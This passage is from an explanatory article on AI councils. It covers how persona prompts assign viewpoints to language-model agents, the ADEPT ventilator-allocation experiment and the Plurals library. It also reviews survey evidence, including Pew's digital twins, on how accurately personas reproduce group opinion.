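# Persona prompts that assign viewpoints to the members of an AI council

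## How viewpoints are assigned to the members of an AI council

An AI council is a set of language-model agents that discuss a question and use a fixed rule to reach a joint decision or recommendation. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text, like the one behind ChatGPT. An agent here is a language model together with its standing instructions and a record of the discussion so far. Researchers have built such councils to compare rules for rationing hospital equipment, criticise transit plans and vote on the provisions of a constitution.

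Each agent holds a seat, which is its place in the council and any voting weight that comes with it. In many councils, the designer also gives each agent a persona prompt, an instruction that tells it whose viewpoint to adopt. The seat list is the full set of personas, including their number and weights. The prompt author decides the seat list and the wording of the personas. This is usually a researcher or software developer, but it can be another language model.

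A persona prompt is ordinary prose that the model receives before the question. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, prints one that begins "You hold the following perspective on this topic". The prompt then describes the perspective and instructs the agent to keep to it throughout and express those positions as its own. Without a persona prompt, the model answers with its default view.

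Councils differ in how they turn a discussion into a result. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers a majority rule (50 per cent of the agents must agree), a supermajority rule (66 per cent) and unanimity. It also covers ballots in which agents cast a single vote, rank the answers, divide points among them or mark the ones they approve. In other councils, an additional agent reads the contributions and writes a joint recommendation without a vote.

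A single model can fill all six seats on a six-member council. The controlling program calls the model repeatedly, each time putting a different persona prompt before the same question and transcript, and records each reply under that seat's name. The members then differ only in their instructions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* uses this arrangement, so the votes are between answers from "the same model with different personas".

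A seat's vote depends on the model as well as the prompt, but the seat list records only the prompt. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), which tests a framework called AI Council, reports that agents tend to converge on one option regardless of the values their prompts assign. When each value perspective ran on a different small model, the concentration of first choices in a child-welfare scenario fell from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) compares the votes of one persona across models. In its experiment, six persona agents debate constitutional provisions and decide by majority, and one of them, the Hegemon, is an adversary. The Hegemon never voted against a provision when it ran on Mistral's model, but did so 94 per cent of the time on Z-AI's.

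### Kinds of assigned viewpoint

Some personas represent stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the decision. An invented example is "You rent a flat beside the proposed tram line. Judge each route by what it does to tenants." Others have an ideology or a moral outlook: "You are a libertarian. Oppose any rule that restricts a voluntary exchange, unless the exchange harms a third party." A demographic persona describes a person by group membership and leaves the opinions to the model: "You are a 67-year-old retired woman in rural Ohio. You finished high school and attend church weekly."

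These prompts differ in how much of the answer they contain. The libertarian prompt states a principle, and a reader who knows the literature can judge whether the agent applies it well. The tenant prompt names an interest, from which a competent arguer can work out a case. The Ohio prompt gives neither, so the model has to fill in what the woman it describes thinks about tram lines. The result can be judged only against what women like her actually think, and their views will differ.

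A task role tells an agent what work to do without assigning it anyone's viewpoint, as in this invented prompt: "You are the fact-checker. Verify every figure in the other members' statements and take no position on the proposal." *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a study of when to overturn majority votes among debating models, includes three real examples. The first opens "You are a meticulous fact-checker and logical auditor", the second describes a balanced analyst who will change an answer only for substantive reasons, and the third describes an intuitive challenger who can be swayed by confident arguments. These prompts set how an agent reasons and how readily it changes its answer. None of them gives the agent a constituency to represent, so there is no reason to ask whether a council made up of task roles represents the public.

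In practice, task roles can be hard to distinguish from viewpoints. For example, a council on hospital policy may include a lawyer whose prompt confines it to what the law requires. This looks like a task role, but once the lawyer and the patients' advocate have equal votes, legal caution becomes one of the viewpoints on the council.

### The ventilator panel

A council of this sort is the subject of the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post for general readers, and Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, documents the same experiment in full. The software is ADEPT, the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit. Its test case is an invented English health system that expects 58 patients in need of a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel has to recommend one of four rules:

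1. Dynamic prognosis. Ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive in the short term. Staff reassess every 48 hours and may withdraw a machine from a patient who has deteriorated and give it to someone else.
2. Lottery for ties. Patients rank by the same prognosis score. If two or more tie for the last machine, a lottery decides, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
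3. One-shot allocation. The first prognosis settles the matter, and no patient loses a ventilator for another's benefit.
4. Essential-worker boost. This works like dynamic prognosis, with an added point for health and infrastructure workers.

Each of two panels had six personas. Four were on both panels: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do) and a consequentialist (who judges actions only by their results). The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The second replaced them with a Kantian deontologist, who reasons from duties, and a legal arbiter, who also voted. Some personas thus represented stakeholders and others represented moral outlooks, but none was defined by demographics.

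One model, OpenAI's o3, wrote every part. The blog post describes "several smaller AI 'personas'", but only their briefs were smaller, as o3 was a frontier model at the time. For each turn, the program assembled a prompt from the persona's file, the scenario, the four rules and the dialogue so far. Each persona made an opening statement, then a rebuttal, then cast a secret ballot with a written justification. The program counted the ballots, and a neutral agent summarised the debate on one page. Some personas drafted amended protocols (the nurse proposed a longer trial of treatment before any withdrawal), but the rules were fixed and nobody could vote for an amendment.

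| Rule | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic prognosis | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Lottery for ties | Disability-rights advocate, Catholic bioethicist, virtue ethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, legal arbiter, consequentialist, nurse |
| One-shot allocation | None | Deontologist, virtue ethicist |
| Essential-worker boost | None | None |

The lottery won by four votes to two on both panels, with a different coalition each time. Three of the four continuing personas changed their vote. (According to the paper's abstract, all four changed their final positions, but the disability-rights advocate backed the lottery twice.) The consequentialist's change was the most striking. On the first panel, it estimated that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more lives than a static rule. On the second, after the legal arbiter had argued that withdrawing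 a ventilator for reallocation had no support in English law, it estimated the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff departures, and concluded that the lottery was the better option. Zohny describes this reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

Zohny attributes the shifts to the new members. That is plausible, since the nurse's and the consequentialist's later justifications echo the legal and moral objections to withdrawal. But each panel debated only once, and o3 ran at a setting that leaves some of its word choice to chance, so the same six personas might have split differently on a second run. Zohny grants that two debates are too few to judge how consistent the results are, and that the lottery may have won both times because o3 itself tends to choose options that look fair or uncontroversial. Putting the question to o3 many times with no persona would test this. If o3 usually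 chose the lottery, the agreement of two differently composed panels would be much less impressive.

The wording of the options also matters. The abstract credits the winning option, the lottery, with avoiding withdrawal, and most of its supporters voted for it for that reason. But the option's text doesn't mention withdrawal, so the personas inferred a ban on withdrawal themselves.

The blog post calls ADEPT a "controlled laboratory for moral reasoning", not an oracle, and the institute and Zohny do not present its result as a verdict on ventilators. In this account, the output is a map of a disagreement. A reader can trace where values conflict and which arguments changed which votes, because the program stores every prompt, reply and ballot. Zohny suggests using it in teaching, in the early testing of policy and to support existing ethics committees. The paper also claims evidence that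 the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome. This holds only if "outcome" includes the coalition and its reasons, since the winning rule stayed the same.

Even as a map, the transcript needs checking, because Zohny found that two academic citations the care ethicist used to support its points were inaccurate. *AGORA* (2026), a transit-planning study in which agents with assigned roles critique and vote on proposals, has a similarly modest goal, "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism." The planners vary the inputs and watch how the result changes, without claiming that real residents would behave like the agents.

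### Where persona prompts come from

Zohny wrote the ventilator personas by hand, drawing on philosophical literature, legal frameworks, professional codes and the published positions of stakeholder groups. Each persona is a plain-text file with a fixed set of fields: a name, a core principle, a theoretical approach, the questions it typically asks, its criteria for deciding, a style of argument, a list of forbidden moves and, in some cases, sources. The disability-rights advocate must reject any option that discriminates. The deontologist may not treat consequences as decisive, and the consequentialist may not appeal to rights unless consequences justify them. Such criteria and forbidden moves nearly settled some of the ballots before the debate began. Hand-written files at least let readers inspect these rules, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute proposes peer review of personas to check whether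 they represent their assigned views.

A language model can also write the personas. Plurals, a software library for building simulated groups of this kind, includes a routine for this, described in its listing on Python's public package index (PyPI's *Plurals*). The developer supplies a seed such as "conservative farmer from rural Iowa", the program puts life-story questions to a model in that character, and the full interview transcript becomes the persona. Every biographical detail beyond the seed is therefore part of the model's portrayal of an Iowa farmer.

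Survey and census records are a firmer basis for personas because the attributes come from a real person. The prompt author rewrites one respondent's data (age, region, education, party and so on) as sentences. In a related method, the researcher groups people who gave similar answers to opinion questions and writes one persona for each cluster. *The Deliberative Deficit* generates its personas from clusters of viewpoints, then checks each one by having a model read the description and pick, from the full list of considerations on the topic, the five that such a person would put first. Each member of a five-agent group receives one of the accepted personas, so that every group contains the whole spread of views. Each cluster gets one agent per group, regardless of how many people belong to it.

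None of these personas has input from the people it resembles. A delegate agent, by contrast, has instructions from a real person who can correct it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* distinguishes simulations from delegates on the grounds that the people being simulated cannot update the simulation.

### Plurals

Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Plurals*, describe the most general of these tools. They start from the premise that a few general-purpose models serve a very mixed public, and that no such model can be neutral on every question. They propose simulating several viewpoints and having them deliberate, instead of searching for one unbiased voice.

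The basic unit is the agent, which has a profile (its standing instructions) and a task (the question it has to answer). If the developer leaves the profile blank, the agent gives the model's default view. Otherwise the developer types in a persona or has the library draw one from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of United States citizens' demographics and political attitudes. The draw can be random or restricted, for instance to Californians under 40. The library picks one real respondent, with a probability based on the survey's population weights, and turns that person's attributes into a second-person description. It then puts the description in a template with instructions for playing the part. Ashkinaze and colleagues mention that models kept closer to their personas when the template included a warning against being "overly polite".

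Next the developer chooses a structure, which determines whose answers each agent sees. In an ensemble, agents answer in parallel without seeing each other's answers. In a chain, each agent builds on the answers before it, and the program can shuffle the order on every cycle. In a debate, two agents take turns. In a graph, the developer draws each connection individually, which allows an unusual kind of weighting. In one of the paper's examples, four agents comment on an email about a workplace incident. One is a woman persona from ANES, and the other three, the human-resources manager, the public-relations officer and the new employee, see her response before writing their own. This gives her influence over the others without an extra vote.

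Combination instructions specify how an agent should use the answers it sees. The library supplies templates that draw on theories of deliberative democracy, which put discussion ahead of vote-counting. One set, based on the earlier theorists, has agents argue rationally and seek consensus. Another, based on later critics, has them value testimony and storytelling and try to clarify a conflict without necessarily settling it. Another template has agents criticise and revise each other's drafts. A moderator, an agent that takes no part in the discussion, can condense the responses into one text. A Plurals group is an AI council in the full sense when it produces a joint recommendation through a moderator or some other fixed rule.

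Because persona sampling is built in, a user can create a panel of 20 ANES citizens with about one line of code. The weighting makes many such panels, pooled, resemble the population in their attributes, but a single panel may not. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will be missing from roughly 36 per cent of panels (0.95 to the power of 20). The survey also leaves out non-citizens, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, and records little about people beyond their demographics and politics.

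The paper reports six case studies, two of which test whether the components work as intended. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet wrote short statements on four political issues, either as plain liberals and conservatives or as ANES personas of the same ideology. The ANES versions used a more varied vocabulary in 76 of 80 comparisons for GPT-4o and in all 80 for Claude Sonnet. The paper calls this "almost true by definition", since more varied prompts should yield more varied text. More varied wording also does not show that the opinions were more varied. In the second, agents debated 30 ballot measures under instructions to favour either rational or emotional argument, and 20 crowdworkers identified from a text, with 89 per cent accuracy, which instruction the agent had received.

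The next three studies tested whether simulated focus groups help a model write for a real audience. In the solar-panel study, one condition asked GPT-4o for a product that conservatives would like. In the other, ten simulated ANES conservatives said what they personally would want from a solar company, and a moderator turned their answers into a pitch. Twenty real conservatives each compared 15 pairs of pitches and preferred the focus-group version 88 per cent of the time. Two studies with liberals used Claude Sonnet and a stronger baseline, in which the model reasoned step by step before answering. Three simulated liberals then criticised the baseline draft, and an agent revised it. Real liberal parents chose the revised charter-school description in 69 per cent of trials, and real liberals chose the revised homeless-shelter proposal in 66 per cent.

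Unlike most evidence on persona systems, these results come from human judges, and they support using personas as a drafting aid. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the personas themselves, because the two versions in the solar study differed in the question as well as the speaker. In early pilots, asking for something conservatives would like led the model to add ideological flourishes, such as a company founded by a veteran, while the personas mostly asked for practical features. A plain request for practical features might have closed part of the gap. None of the three experiments compared the simulated conservatives' or liberals' opinions with those of real ones, and a pitch can please an audience even if the simulated focus group behind it got that audience's views wrong.

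The sixth study gave moderators a set of values and had them refuse requests that conflicted with those values. They decided correctly in 91 per cent of 360 cases. Moderators instructed to prevent physical harm let through 28 of the 90 requests they should have refused, while those instructed to prevent environmental harm made no errors. Instructions of the same form can evidently be fully effective for one value and only partly effective for another.

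### What a council may claim to deliver

A council's designers may claim that it provides a range of arguments, as the ventilator panel does when it lays out the case for and against each rule. They may claim that it forecasts what groups of people think. For example, the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Agora*, a training tool (unrelated to the transit study), builds each persona from an interview with a real person and predicts whether that persona would support a policy. Or they may claim that the council's decision has a mandate, meaning that people have reason to accept it because of who took part in making it.

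Each claim needs different evidence. Readers can test an argument on its merits, regardless of who is meant to hold it. A forecast has to match the answers that real members of the group give. A council has a mandate only if the people bound by its decision authorised it to decide, and even perfectly accurate personas cannot establish that.

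## Misplacement: whether a persona holds the views of its group

Misplacement makes a council's forecasts go wrong. It occurs when a persona takes a position that its group does not hold, or when the share of personas taking a position is very different from the share of the group that holds it. For example, if 30 per cent of the tenants along a planned tram line oppose it, a tenant persona that opposes the line expresses a view that some tenants hold. But if nine out of ten tenant personas oppose it, they misrepresent the tenants as a group.

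A single council can't show whether a persona holds the views of its group, because each seat casts only one vote, which can't be compared with a survey percentage. Researchers therefore give hundreds or thousands of personas a survey that people have already answered, then compare the results. A persona that answers survey questions in place of a person is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample.

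### The average gap and the direction of differences

The average gap measures how far the personas' percentages are from the people's. For each answer option, the researcher takes the difference between the two percentages, ignores the sign, and averages the differences across the options. The abortion question in Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a test of synthetic polling that the US polling organisation published in September 2026, gives a worked case:

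| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (%) | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 |
| Synthetic respondents (%) | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

The mean of the four gaps is 10.5 percentage points. Averaging over all the questions gives the figure for a whole survey.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the question divides opinion. If the two "legal" answers on abortion are merged, and the two "illegal" answers likewise, people split 60 to 39 and synthetic respondents 62 to 37, a gap of 2 points. A council that voted on "legal or illegal" would therefore roughly match the public here, but one that chose among all four options would miss everyone who thinks abortion should always be illegal.

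The other common measure is whether personas get the direction of differences between groups right. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), 56 per cent of Democrats and 17 per cent of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, thought that the war with Iran would leave the Iranian people worse off. Among synthetic respondents, the figures were 94 and 13 per cent. The direction is right, but the gap is 81 points instead of 39, about twice its real size. Over many questions, a researcher can count how often the direction is correct, or correlate the personas' group differences with the real ones.

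Personas can do well on direction and still have a large average gap. In a Pew survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans found it acceptable for people to film immigration officers, compared with 99 and 72 per cent of their synthetic counterparts. The synthetic difference between the parties was 27 points, close to the real 28, but the synthetic figures were 11 points too high for Democrats and 12 points too high for Republicans.

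On seven of Pew's questions about Donald Trump, immigration enforcement and Iran, the synthetic respondents got the direction of the party difference right every time. They exaggerated its size on five and understated it on one. Almost any reader of American news could guess which party scores higher on these questions. Direction is also the less useful measure for a council, because knowing that Democrats favour a policy more than Republicans do doesn't show whether a majority of either party favours it.

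### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the silicon sample in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned each respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies, the survey from which Plurals draws its personas, into a first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other attributes. They then had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", or its equivalent for another election.

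| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 (%) | Republican share, survey (%) | Same vote as the matching person (%) | Same vote, independents only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 85 | 59 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 87 | 62 |
| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 89 | 53 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result. In another of the paper's studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 per cent of the lists that people had in fact written. In a third study, GPT-3 predicted one survey answer from eleven others, and the associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data.

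Argyle and colleagues used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real groups. They argued that a model contains many biases, one for each group, and that the right backstory selects among them. They concluded that researchers studying US politics could "confidently" use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They did not claim that the model could simulate a particular individual.

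The vote results are impressive for a model of that age, but much of the accuracy came from the backstories, which included party and ideology. Those two facts nearly determine how a committed partisan votes. GPT-3 matched the votes of strong partisans 97 per cent of the time and those of weak partisans 74 to 82 per cent of the time. It did little better than chance on pure independents, whose backstories gave the least information about how they would vote.

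In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider range of opinions. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults, to compare nine models with 60 demographic groups. To account for the order of the answers, they calculated the least movement along the answer scale that would turn one set of answers into the other, divided it by the greatest possible movement, and subtracted the result from 1. On the abortion question above, the movement is 0.23 steps per respondent on a scale three steps long, so the score is about 0.92. A score this close to 1 can therefore accompany an average gap of 10.5 points.

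Without a persona, every model was further from the general public than any of the 60 groups. On most topics the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Santurkar and colleagues then gave the models one of 22 group identities on 500 contentious questions. They tried three ways of stating the identity and kept whichever worked best on each question, which favours the models. Most models moved only modestly towards the group's views, and by a similar amount for every group. The groups that a model had represented badly by default were therefore still represented worse than the others.

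These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies used different prompts and questions. Argyle and colleagues supplied a detailed backstory and asked for a vote, while Santurkar and colleagues supplied a single group label and asked about topics ranging from guns to personal relationships. A demographic persona in a council is often closer to a single label than to a detailed backstory.

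Testing personas against published election results leaves another doubt, since the model may have read about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by fixing its predictions five weeks before the vote. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how each would vote. The personas' predictions of the margin between the parties had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. The personas picked nine of the 14 winners and the polls picked ten. These figures rest on preliminary returns, and 14 races are too few to show a real difference between nine and ten correct picks, but the personas were not far behind the polls.

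Compared with a large voter survey, the personas also got the direction of most demographic differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The largest errors were for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also failed on independents, and a far stronger model still has this weakness.

### Pew Research Center's experiment

Pew Research Center's September 2026 study is the most thorough test so far on a broad range of opinions. It used digital twins, personas that each copy one real person. Pew built a twin for every panel member in its samples from three 2026 surveys, which gave 6,700 twins for January, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

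Each twin's prompt held far more than a typical council persona. It included the person's age, education, race, income, county, religious attendance, party, and vote in 2022 and 2024, along with 71 answers they had given to a political survey in 2025. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social-science expert, also wrote a short set of inferences about each person for the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey one question at a time, with the twin's earlier answers visible. Each twin received the questions in the same order and language as its human counterpart. Because each twin copied someone who had taken the survey, sampling luck cannot explain the differences.

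Across nearly 300 questions, Pew Research Center found an average gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was above 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions, and some individual answers were off by more than 40. Most groups fared worse than the public as a whole:

| Group | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans | 16.1 |
| Democrats | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
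| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |

The overall error is lower partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. When asked whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in Iran, the Democratic twins were 9 points too low and the Republican twins 29 points too high, so the total was only 10 points too high. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* shows the same pattern more strongly, with an error of 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. A council that gives seats to particular groups depends on the accuracy of each group's answers, so a low overall error is weak evidence that its members represent their groups accurately.

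In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew's chapter on overall accuracy, Smith (2026) notes that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Verasight found group differences that were too small in both of its tests. A prompt author therefore can't correct for misplacement by shrinking every difference by a fixed amount, because the size and even the direction of the correction would vary with the model, the prompt and the question.

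Many of the errors were nearly unanimous answers. The twins' answers put the share of Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup at 97 per cent (the real figure was 43), the share of Republicans viewing Israel favourably at 95 per cent (58), and the share of Democrats calling billionaires bad for the country at 86 per cent (45). On trade with China, Pew Research Center reports that 98 per cent of all twins answered that China benefited more, 56 points above the real share. On 47 per cent of questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents.

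The way models produce single answers may explain part of this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model correctly described a 70 to 30 split between two outcomes. When asked to draw one outcome at a time, it gave the more common one in all 200 calls. If personas work the same way, those drawn from a group that divides 70 to 30 will all give the same answer, even though the model can describe the split correctly. Pew also notes in its methodology that asking a model directly for a group's percentages generally gives more accurate results than polling individual personas. Pew chose twins because they show where a model goes wrong, whereas a council has to use individual personas because each seat must give its own answer.

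On opinion questions that offered "not sure", Pew Research Center found that 4 per cent of twins chose it, compared with 16 per cent of people, although the prompt told the model that ignorance and mistakes were realistic. The twins also answered 13 factual questions correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Almost all the twins (98 per cent) answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52 per cent of adults. A council of such personas will therefore seldom represent people who haven't heard of the issue.

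Timing explains some of the misses, because a model learns from text up to a cut-off date and opinion changes afterwards. Trump's approval fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the twins stayed at 46 per cent in both months. But the average gap was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that Pew had asked in earlier years, so the twins were evidently no more accurate on repeated questions.

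#### The same twins on another model

Pew ran the January survey a second time with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus 4.6. The average gaps were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, while Opus tended to choose those in the middle. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 65 per cent approved of him very strongly, compared with 88 per cent of the GPT twins and 46 per cent of the Opus twins. All of the GPT twins were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 69 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of the Opus twins.

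On some questions, most of a model's personas held the opposite view to most of the real group. For example, 74 per cent of real Republicans viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favourably. Opus's figure was 85 per cent, but 63 per cent of GPT-5.1's Republican personas viewed him unfavourably.

Neither model had a subject on which it was reliably better. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions from January on which at least one model had an average gap of five points or less. They include questions about retirement savings, the cost of housing, police searches and the effect of tariffs. Without the human answers, a prompt author could not have predicted which model to trust on each question.

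#### Limits of the evidence

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 both ran at a low reasoning setting, so they reasoned little before each answer, and a higher setting might have given different results. Most of the questions were about politics, all came from surveys of US adults, and many were about events of the previous few months. Pew expects that newer models and better prompts could reduce the errors. Verasight reports that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help in its tests, but Verasight competes with the product it was testing.

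There is less evidence from other countries. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to compare two ways of generating a silicon sample for a rarely studied national population, and finds that both samples differ meaningfully from the human one. Survey results also may not apply to councils. Council members argue in open-ended text, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that opinions measured by multiple choice may not carry over to it.

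### Questions on which personas do better

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report more encouraging results. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the background data and pre-2023 answers of people in LISS, a Dutch survey panel, and tested them on the same people's later answers. The personas brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, especially on subjects tied to stable attributes and values. They did best where people's answers vary little and worst on subjective questions, divided groups and rare opinions. They were still limited in predicting individuals' answers. The distribution of people's answers affected performance more than the choice of model did.

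The strongest figure comes from consumer research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The model wrote its reaction to each product in free text, and a program scored this text by comparing it with reference statements. The scores reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90 per cent of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same survey twice. Ranking is easier than estimating a percentage, because the order can be right even if every score is too high. The free-text method may also have helped, since the model did not have to pick an option.

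The same paper describes a test on the European Social Survey in which the prompt either gave the respondent's country or left it out. Without the country, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was -0.03, so the model's answers carried no information about how countries differ. With the country, the correlation rose to 0.52. So even a crude persona can improve considerably on the default view, though a good deal of misplacement remains and results varied widely across questions.

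Personas are also somewhat useful for predicting how people react to a change. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulated respondents predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. These experiments compare the answers of people who were given different wordings or information, so an error that is the same in every version doesn't affect the comparison.

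*Probable but Not Valid* also describes a model trained on years of data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The model was good at predicting answers that individuals had skipped, but less good at predicting answers to questions the survey had never asked. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) finds that some attitudes are consistently easier to predict than others across three families of language model. On an item about sovereignty, the language models averaged 23 per cent accuracy, while a conventional statistical model trained on real answers reached 56 per cent.

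Personas are therefore most reliable on questions whose answers follow from a stable trait and on which a group largely agrees. People rarely convene a council for such questions. They usually convene one to discuss a proposal that divides the public and that no survey has covered, such as the route of a tram line. The evidence gives the least reason to expect accurate personas on these proposals.

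### From a misplaced persona to a false majority

When such answers become votes, a council can misreport public opinion. On Pew's question about India, 30 per cent of adults said that the country's influence in the world had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 88 per cent of the twins. A council that drew its members from the twins would report that the public thinks India's influence is growing, whether it required a simple majority or a two-thirds supermajority.

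Suppose that the nine members of a council vote independently, and that each member's chance of answering "stronger" equals the share of people giving that answer in the population the member comes from. Nine real adults would produce a majority for "stronger" about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for nine twins.

Adding seats makes the problem worse. A false majority would be practically certain among 99 twins but would almost never occur among 99 real adults. A larger sample reduces error from chance, but misplacement is an error in the answers themselves. When Verasight increased its synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

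A smaller gap than the one on the India question can still reverse a yes-or-no vote. An error of 12 points can do so whenever the true share is between 38 and 62 per cent, as it tends to be on contested questions. On Pew's question about civilian casualties in Iran, an error of 10 points turned a minority into a majority, since 41 per cent of adults but 51 per cent of the twins thought the United States was doing enough to prevent them. On abortion, the majority of the twins, like the majority of adults, favoured legality.

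A council's outcome can also depend on which model it runs on. Pew asked whether Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies because he is a Republican president. Among Republicans, 61 per cent said there was no such obligation. Opus 4.6's estimate of that figure was 81 per cent, and GPT-5.1's was 27 per cent. A council of Republican personas would therefore reject the obligation on Opus 4.6 and affirm it on GPT-5.1, even with the same seats and prompts.

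## Flattening and caricature: one voice for a varied group

A persona can vote as most of its group would and still represent the group poorly. Suppose 60 per cent of the tenants along a planned tram line support it. A tenant persona that votes for the line sides with the majority, but the council hears nothing from the 40 per cent who oppose the line, and it hears only one reason for supporting it when the supporters may have several.

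Flattening means that personas of one group differ from each other much less than the group's real members do. Ten tenant personas that all support the line flatten the tenants, and they also overstate the tenants' support, which is really 60 per cent. These two faults usually occur together in votes but can occur separately in arguments. Six supporters and four opponents would match the tenants' real split, but if all six supporters gave the same reason, the panel's views would still vary less than the real tenants' do.

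A persona is a caricature when it exaggerates the traits or opinions that distinguish its group, as when a tenant persona turns a question about the colour of the trams into one about rent. This caricature has some truth in it, since tenants have more reason than homeowners to worry about rent. Essentialising goes further and treats a trait or opinion as part of belonging to the group, as though renting a flat determined what a person thinks. Labelling a seat "the tenant" encourages readers to essentialise tenants even when the seat's vote is accurate.

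### Group members and outsiders who imitate them

One experiment compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. The identities were defined by race, gender, a combination of the two, age or disability. The models were Llama-2, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. Each received the instruction "Speak from the perspective of", followed by an identity and "living in America".

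For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members of the group and 100 people outside it. The members answered as themselves, and the outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then collected 100 answers from each model and measured which set of human answers the model's answers resembled more. The concern is that a model may have learned about blind people mainly from what sighted people write, in which case its blind persona would sound like a sighted person's imitation, even if nothing in the answer were false.

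All the answers were free text. One question was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Others were about policy, on topics chosen because opinion on them varies most with that aspect of identity (health care and criminal justice for race, immigration and guns for gender). Some participants also explained whether certain messages were toxic, or reworded gloomy sentences in a positive way. To compare the answers, the researchers counted shared words and word pairs, and measured the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They also rated each answer on a five-point scale, for instance from conservative to liberal.

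The researchers conclude that models tend to misportray groups by sounding like outsiders. The evidence was weakest on the toxicity and rewording tasks. The test also depends on members and outsiders answering differently, and in many cases the researchers found no significant difference. Where members and outsiders sound alike, a model's being slightly closer to one of them means little. The clearest differences were for Black people, and Black women in particular.

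Replacing a label such as "a Black woman" with a name, as in "You are Ebony Washington", tended to produce answers closer to those of real members, with a few exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. Names made less difference for White men and women. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), an evaluation of ways to word demographic personas, suggests that this may be because explicit labels are tied more directly to generalisations about the group in the training text. Names can convey only a few traits, however, since a surname can hint at ethnicity but no name indicates that someone is dyslexic or rents a flat.

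### How much variety a group keeps

The same experiment measured variety among the 100 answers for each identity and question in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the others
- the average distance between the embeddings of two answers
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of points on the five-point scale that at least one answer reached

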